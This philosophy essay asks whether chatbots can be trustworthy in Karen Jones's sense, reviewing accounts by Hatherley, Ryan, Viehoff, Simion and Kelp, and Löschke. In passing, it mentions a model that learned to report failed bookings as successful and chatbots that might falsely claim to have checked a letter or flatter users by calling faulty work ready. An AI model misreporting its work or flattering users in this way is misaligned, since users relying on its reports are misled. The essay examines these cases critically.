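A chatbot could pass all these tests. It could find the two dates in the woman's letter, take more trouble when no lawyer will read it, give her news she would rather not hear, and warn her early about what it can't check. Many philosophers would still deny that it meets Jones's condition, because they think an AI system has nothing in it that her dependence could move. Others think that trust doesn't require the condition.

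### Whether AI has motives

Hatherley starts from Baier's, Hardin's and Jones's accounts of trust, in which trusting someone includes an expectation about their motives. AI systems, he writes, "lack motivation entirely". If both premises are true, AI systems are the wrong kind of thing to trust in any of these senses, and a person who says she trusts one can only mean that she relies on it, as she relies on the sun to rise in the east. Hatherley thinks this matters for medicine, because doctors will have to defer to systems that diagnose better than they do. A patient with a chronic illness, who has seen the same doctor for 15 years, would depend less on someone who cares how he is and more on a system that doesn't.

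Hatherley argues for the premise about trust but states the premise about AI without argument. Few people would have asked for one in 2020, when his examples included programs that detect eye disease in images. Such a program receives an image of the retina but no information about how much the patient depends on the result. A chatbot receives the woman's sentence about filing tomorrow, and post-training has shaped how it responds to sentences like that.

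Hatherley could reply that something can respond without having a motive. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, but it doesn't want anybody to get out. An observer could distinguish the alarm from a neighbour who does want you to get out, because she bangs on the door if you don't hear her shouting and doesn't bother if she knows you are away. A chatbot that reported the two dates despite an instruction to comment only on style, and took less trouble when a lawyer was going to read the letter, would resemble the neighbour more than the alarm. Hatherley might still say that it only serves ends its developers gave it.

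He also argues from responsibility. Trusting a doctor places an obligation on her, and her patient can blame her if she fails to meet it. If an AI system misses a fatal illness, we blame its designers, the hospital or the supervising doctor. This counts against saying that a system owes its users anything. But Jones's condition concerns what moves the trusted party, and a person can be moved without being fully responsible. A six-year-old who has agreed to feed a neighbour's rabbit may go every day because the neighbour is counting on him, though nobody would blame him as they would an adult if he forgot.

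Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches Hatherley's conclusion by comparing three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that he will do what you rely on him to do, whatever his motive. The affective account, which Ryan takes from Baier and Jones, adds an expectation of goodwill, and the normative account adds an expectation that he will do what he ought to do. Ryan argues that AI fits only the rational account, which he thinks describes reliance rather than trust. He argues that AI doesn't meet the affective account because it has no emotional states, or the normative account because nobody can hold it responsible.

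Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, systems built for specific or limited tasks, because he considers anything more general speculative. A chatbot that checks visa letters, translates poems and writes computer code doesn't fit this definition well. But a system could do many things and still have no motives, so Ryan could extend his argument to chatbots without much trouble.

He also has practical reasons for avoiding the word "trust". It encourages people to think of AI as human, and it draws attention away from the people who build and sell it. Chatbots make the first problem worse. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues write in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that users can experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", partly because it calls itself "I" and answers follow-up questions. The more human it seems, the more users tend to trust what it tells them. The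 second problem seems avoidable, since patients trust nurses and hospitals still have to answer for nurses' mistakes.

### Trust without the condition

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, begins with people's remarks that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or don't trust their phone's battery to last. He describes three recent accounts that take such talk literally. For Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will come through, and people can trust even a rope or the ground in this way. Ferrario and colleagues describe a "simple trust", in which a person plans to rely on something without seeking further information about what it can do. Nickel, in a later paper than the one about Professor Zorn, holds that we trust something when we give it discretion over a thing we value and expect it to serve its purpose, and that we blame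 its designers if it fails.

On all three accounts, the woman with the visa letter can trust her chatbot whether or not it is moved by her dependence. The accounts also change the verdict on older examples. Viehoff points out that Nguyen would have to say Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

Viehoff asks which concept of trust it would be best for people to have, rather than which account of trust is true. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. He thinks the choice of concept wouldn't matter if everybody used the same one and knew what they were doing. In practice, a company may call its assistant trustworthy because it makes few mistakes, and a customer may take this to mean that it looks out for her. Several critics worry that such talk serves to make people less sceptical of AI products. Viehoff replies that the main arguments against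 extending the word are not decisive. He also thinks the critics overlook that the narrow concept limits our ability to *distrust* things that aren't agents.

Holding that only agents are open to trust and distrust has a drawback, though probably a small one. A woman whose companion app pleads with her not to leave has good reason to be wary of it. On this view she can't properly distrust the app, but she can still refuse to rely on it and distrust the company that built it. Jones left room for this in a passage from her 1996 article that Ryan quotes, where she places "various forms of relying on and taking for granted" between trust and distrust.

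Jones's argument about what the concept of trust is for gives a reason to keep the concept narrow. Al uses this argument in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*. As Viehoff reports Al's reasoning, trusting other people helps us overcome our dependence on them because our trust can motivate them to come through, but it can't motivate an artefact. Using one word for both would therefore hide a difference we need to know about when we decide whether to tell someone that we are counting on them.

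Experiments can partly answer whether our trust can motivate an artefact. So far, telling language models that an answer matters has seldom made them more accurate, which supports Al's view. But the experiments tested particular models, so they don't show that no artefact could respond. If one did respond to people's dependence as Jones describes, Al's reasoning would support applying the word "trust" to it.

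### Functions and credibility

Another group of philosophers agrees that trustworthiness is more than reliability, but looks for the difference outside psychology. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer needn't change if we learn that cars have no goodwill. On their account, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations. An artefact gets its obligations from its functions, much as a heart ought to pump blood because that is its function.

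Some functions come from a designer's intentions and others from a history of success. Hearts, for example, exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood and so benefited the creatures that had them. Simion and Kelp can use this second source to criticise bad designs. A cancer-detection system designed to crash whenever it scanned a simple tumour would be working as intended when it crashed, but it wouldn't be doing what such systems ought to do.

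Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, objects that a history of success can give a system the wrong function. YouTube's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, even when that means showing them conspiracy theories. If this function counts, the system is perfectly trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, which Carter thinks can't be right. Simion and Kelp could instead count only the function of representing the world accurately. That would include a cancer-detection system but exclude most recent AI. A system that writes computer programs is useful rather than accurate, and Carter describes ChatGPT as built to put fluency ahead of accuracy when the two conflict.

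Replying in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that YouTube's system may be perfectly trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, although what he does is abhorrent. Moral norms bear on whether we should use such a system but not, in their view, on how trustworthy it is.

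This is consistent, but it doesn't help the woman much. If a history of success gives her chatbot its function, that history includes raters preferring its answers and customers continuing to pay for them. Its function might then be to please people, and a chatbot that called a faulty letter ready because she loved the letter would be doing its job. Kelp and Simion could answer that people also keep using chatbots because chatbots find mistakes, so finding mistakes is one of their functions. Even so, the chatbot would have the same obligation to every user. A washing machine ought to clean a shirt whether or not the shirt's owner is getting married tomorrow. On Jones's account, the fact that the woman files tomorrow and has nobody else to ask is itself a reason to take care. Developers could make responding to such facts part of a chatbot's function. The function account would then require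 much the same conduct as Jones's, but only because that was the chatbot's job.

Kelp and Simion also make a practical argument. Some systems now detect certain cancers much better than doctors do, and patients who don't trust them may refuse to rely on them. Telling these patients that AI might deserve trust one day, when it has a will, doesn't help them. This is a good reason to show patients how accurate the systems are, but a weaker reason to redefine trustworthiness, since a patient may want to know whether anyone involved cares what happens to him.

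Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, looks for that care in the people around the system, arguing that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people. An engineer at the chatbot's company might plant wrong dates in test letters because she knows somebody will file a letter without anyone else checking it. She would be moved by the dependence of people she will never meet, like a Professor Zorn who writes for whichever student reads her comments. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well. For example, if the engineers test only letters in fluent English, the chatbot might miss more mistakes in letters from people still learning the language.

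Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, accepts that AI lacks goodwill and proposes that models that give expert advice should be credible as well as trustworthy. A credible adviser knows her field, is truthful, and gives you the expert reasons to weigh for yourself, whereas a trustworthy adviser considers everything that bears on your good. Löschke therefore requires a language model not to nudge people towards a particular choice, not to tell them what they want to hear, and to be clear about where its expertise ends. He adds that people should weigh a model's advice alongside their other evidence instead of letting it replace their own reasons.

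A model that met these requirements would tell the woman that she had asked for the wrong visa, however much she loved her letter. But truthfulness is also a matter of motive. Löschke describes it as an orientation towards truth, and he grants that it has to mean something else for a model. If rules of conduct can replace caring about truth, similar rules could presumably replace goodwill. He seems to agree, since he thinks alignment with ethical values can do this when we call AI trustworthy. Credibility also doesn't require putting the most important problem first, which matters most to someone in a hurry. A credible adviser could truthfully list 30 misplaced commas before the conflicting dates. Someone moved by the fact that the woman files tomorrow would put the dates first.

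### A reply without the thought

Suppose the chatbot points out the two expiry dates in the woman's letter and tells her to correct the mistake before she files tomorrow. A sceptic says that it is only mimicking someone who is moved by her dependence. We can't tell from the reply whether this is true, because a proofreader who cared about her would write much the same. We need to know what the sceptic thinks is missing, since Jones's condition may not require it.

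The chatbot may have no thought that anyone is counting on it. Jones's 1996 definition requires this thought, because it is what moves the trusted person. The 2012 definition concerns only how someone *would* respond if another person were counting on her, so Kant could be trustworthy about the time even before he knew his neighbours relied on him. But nobody can respond to dependence she cannot register, so a system without that ability meets neither definition.

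In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) think that all AI systems fail Jones's condition. They point out that the affective and normative accounts require a trusted party to be aware that someone has placed trust in it, and they argue that AI systems, being inanimate, aren't aware of this. If awareness means conscious experience, this may be true, but Jones doesn't mention experience. If it means registering a fact and using it to decide what to do, we can test for it. Language models have registered that a user's dose was dangerous although she hadn't said so, but Jones's condition also requires them to register who is counting on whom.

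A chatbot that reacted only to the word "tomorrow" could still have found the two dates, and the sceptic would be right about it. If a chatbot instead changed its reply when the woman mentioned a lawyer, and used her situation to decide which mistake to report first, the sceptic would have to look for something else missing.

### A thought that stands for something else

A chatbot may register that the woman is counting on it but respond with a careful check only because that will please her, which would make it like the frightened cook. Jones's 1996 wording excludes such cases with the word "directly". The 2012 definition doesn't contain that word, but it still excludes the cook because the chef's counting on him is not his reason for making the sauce.

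The reply about the two dates doesn't show whether the model meets the condition or imitates it, because the reply both helps the woman and pleases her. The letter she loves or the automatic filing service would give better evidence, because helping her in those cases wins no approval.

The sceptic's "only" matters because people can care and also want approval. Most human proofreaders enjoy being thanked, and we don't conclude that their care is fake. Some care may likewise remain when Jones's test removes the incentive. A chatbot might report 90% of serious mistakes when doing so pleases people and 70% when it doesn't, but still report more of them to people who have nobody else to ask. It would be responding partly to approval and partly to dependence. Whether it met Jones's condition would depend on whether its response to dependence was strong enough to make dependence a compelling reason.

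### A character who cares

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and others have described conversation with a chatbot as role play. On this view, the assistant is a character and the model produces its lines. The sceptic can then accept that the assistant is moved by the woman's dependence, as a nurse in a novel is moved by her patients, but deny that the model is. This view fits well with the finding that models use the same internal directions for an emotion whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story.

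The comparison with fiction is weaker than it looks, because a nurse in a novel can't treat the reader, whereas the chatbot has found a mistake in a real letter. The chatbot is more like an actor who diagnosed and treated members of the audience, which would be practising medicine even if he thought he was only acting.

Still, a character can claim to have done things that the system behind it has not. If you ask a chatbot to think of an animal for you to guess, it may say that it has one in mind before its internal state has settled on one. Similarly, it could tell the woman that it has double-checked her dates when it hasn't, because a conscientious assistant would say so. Something like this happened when a model trained on simulated users' ratings learned to report that failed bookings had succeeded. A researcher could measure the gap by comparing how often a chatbot claims to have checked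 a letter twice with how many more mistakes it finds when it says so.

The sceptic can also point out that an actor has a life outside the part. He may play a devoted father and then go home without a thought for the child. If a model pursued some aim of its own through the assistant character, such as a good grade, it would be like this actor, and also like the cook. But the model may have no aims apart from those of whatever character it is producing, and then there is nobody behind the character who fails to care. We don't conclude that a friend is only pretending to care whether you get to hospital just because her brain cells don't care.

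A brain normally supports one person, however, while the same model, given different instructions, can produce either the assistant who warns the woman or a swindler who wants her savings. The assistant's concern for her is therefore a poor guide to what the model would do in other circumstances. People have roles too, and a conscientious doctor may respond in this way only to her own patients, but different instructions wouldn't turn her into a swindler.

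Jones's definitions don't say what the trusted party has to be made of, and in 1996 she allowed it to be a firm or a government body. The 2012 definition requires the same party to have both the competence and the response. The assistant's ability to compare dates is the model's, so the best candidate is the model while it is playing this assistant. That definition also makes trustworthiness relative to a person and a domain, so a response that lasts only while the model plays the assistant could still count.

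How easily the response disappears matters to the woman. A researcher could change the company's instructions so that the assistant plays a brisk clerk, a bored teenager or a pirate, and compare how carefully it writes letters that a lawyer will read and letters that nobody else will. If the model takes more care over the second group in every role, the response belongs to more than one character. If it does so only as the gentle assistant, the woman's protection depends on instructions that she didn't write and probably can't see.

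### Nothing felt

Perhaps the sceptic means that the chatbot feels nothing, which was Ryan's objection under the affective account. But the title of Jones's 1996 article, *Trust as an Affective Attitude*, refers to the attitude of the person who trusts. Jones looked for goodwill in the person trusted; goodwill needn't involve warm feeling, and her 2012 definition leaves it out. The word "moved" suggests emotion, but we also say that an argument moved someone to change her vote.

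Jones defines taking something as a reason by the role it plays in deliberation. Some philosophers will object that nothing can be a reason for a being without experiences, which is a serious position but, given her definition, needs a separate argument. Jones also allows that people can trust firms, which counts against reading a requirement of feeling into her account.

It is very hard to say what evidence would show that a chatbot feels concern. Heersmink and colleagues recount how the Google computer scientist Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient after talking with it about religion, emotions and fears. A model trained on human writing would probably talk fluently about fear whether or not it felt any. The emotion vectors found inside Claude don't settle whether it feels concern either.

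Whether a chatbot needs feelings depends on what the person is relying on it for. The woman with the visa letter needs the right date, so she loses nothing she was counting on if the chatbot feels nothing. But a man who has talked to a chatbot every evening since his wife died may be counting on it to care how he is. If caring involves feeling something, a chatbot without feelings can't do that, however well worded its replies are. On the 2012 definition, it would lack competence in that domain.

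### Learning from examples

One argument holds that this testing is unnecessary because any concern a language model shows must be a copy, given how the model acquired it. Language models learned to write considerate replies by predicting what people write, and developers then rewarded the replies that people liked. Hardin had a similar thought long before chatbots. In a passage that Hatherley quotes, he says he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests.

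Children also begin by copying. A boy hears his mother ask guests how they are getting home, and he starts to ask it too. At first he asks even the woman from next door, who only has to cross the garden. A few years later he asks only when it is late, and if a guest has missed the last bus he offers her the sofa. He still uses his mother's words, but now because a guest might be stranded. We would not call this an imitation of concern just because he first learned the question as a phrase.

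According to Jones, having the concept of trustworthiness helps make people trustworthy, and something comparable may happen in language models. For example, training a small Claude model to write about honesty also made it more honest about its own work. Models also learn from texts that describe how an AI assistant should behave, some of which developers write for that purpose. Descriptions of a trustworthy assistant could therefore help make a model trustworthy.

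The argument from copying therefore fails as a general rule, for the same reason as the argument from raters' rewards. Hardin's automaton doesn't support it either, because his condition on trust differs from Jones's. He requires the other party to have interests of its own that include yours, and an automaton may have no interests. Jones requires only that someone's dependence be the reason for the response.

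The differences between the child and the model give the sceptic a better argument, though. A child knows what it is like to wait for someone who doesn't come, while a model has only read about it, though in more accounts than any person could finish. This may be enough to recognise the situation, as a nurse can understand a pain she has never had, but the comparison is imperfect because the nurse has felt other pains.

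The other difference is that a model is often corrected by someone it hasn't let down. When a girl forgets to meet her friend, the friend is upset with her, and she learns from that. A rater who judges visa advice doesn't need it himself, so his preferences can teach a model what looks dependable to someone who isn't depending on it. This makes it more likely that the model has learned to seem caring without caring, though it doesn't prove that any particular model has. It also gives developers a reason to train on what happened to people after they relied on a model's answers.

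People also vary in how well they learned to respond to others' dependence. Some of us keep our word mostly because we would be embarrassed not to, and more than a quarter of the dictators in Vanberg's experiment broke a promise for 4 euros. Few people would meet Jones's condition if their responses had to be free of copying, habit and the wish for approval. Heersmink and colleagues mention "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging other creatures against an inflated picture of human abilities.

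Children also go on learning after they have let someone down. Viehoff suggests that trust can shape norms about responsibility and accountability. With chatbots this probably works through the companies, which may improve a product if enough customers complain that it failed them. This works less well between the woman and her chatbot. If the office refuses her application over a date and she writes "I was counting on you", the chatbot will apologise, but her message won't in itself change how the model treats someone who files tomorrow, whereas a friend who had let her down would remember it the next time she asked for help.
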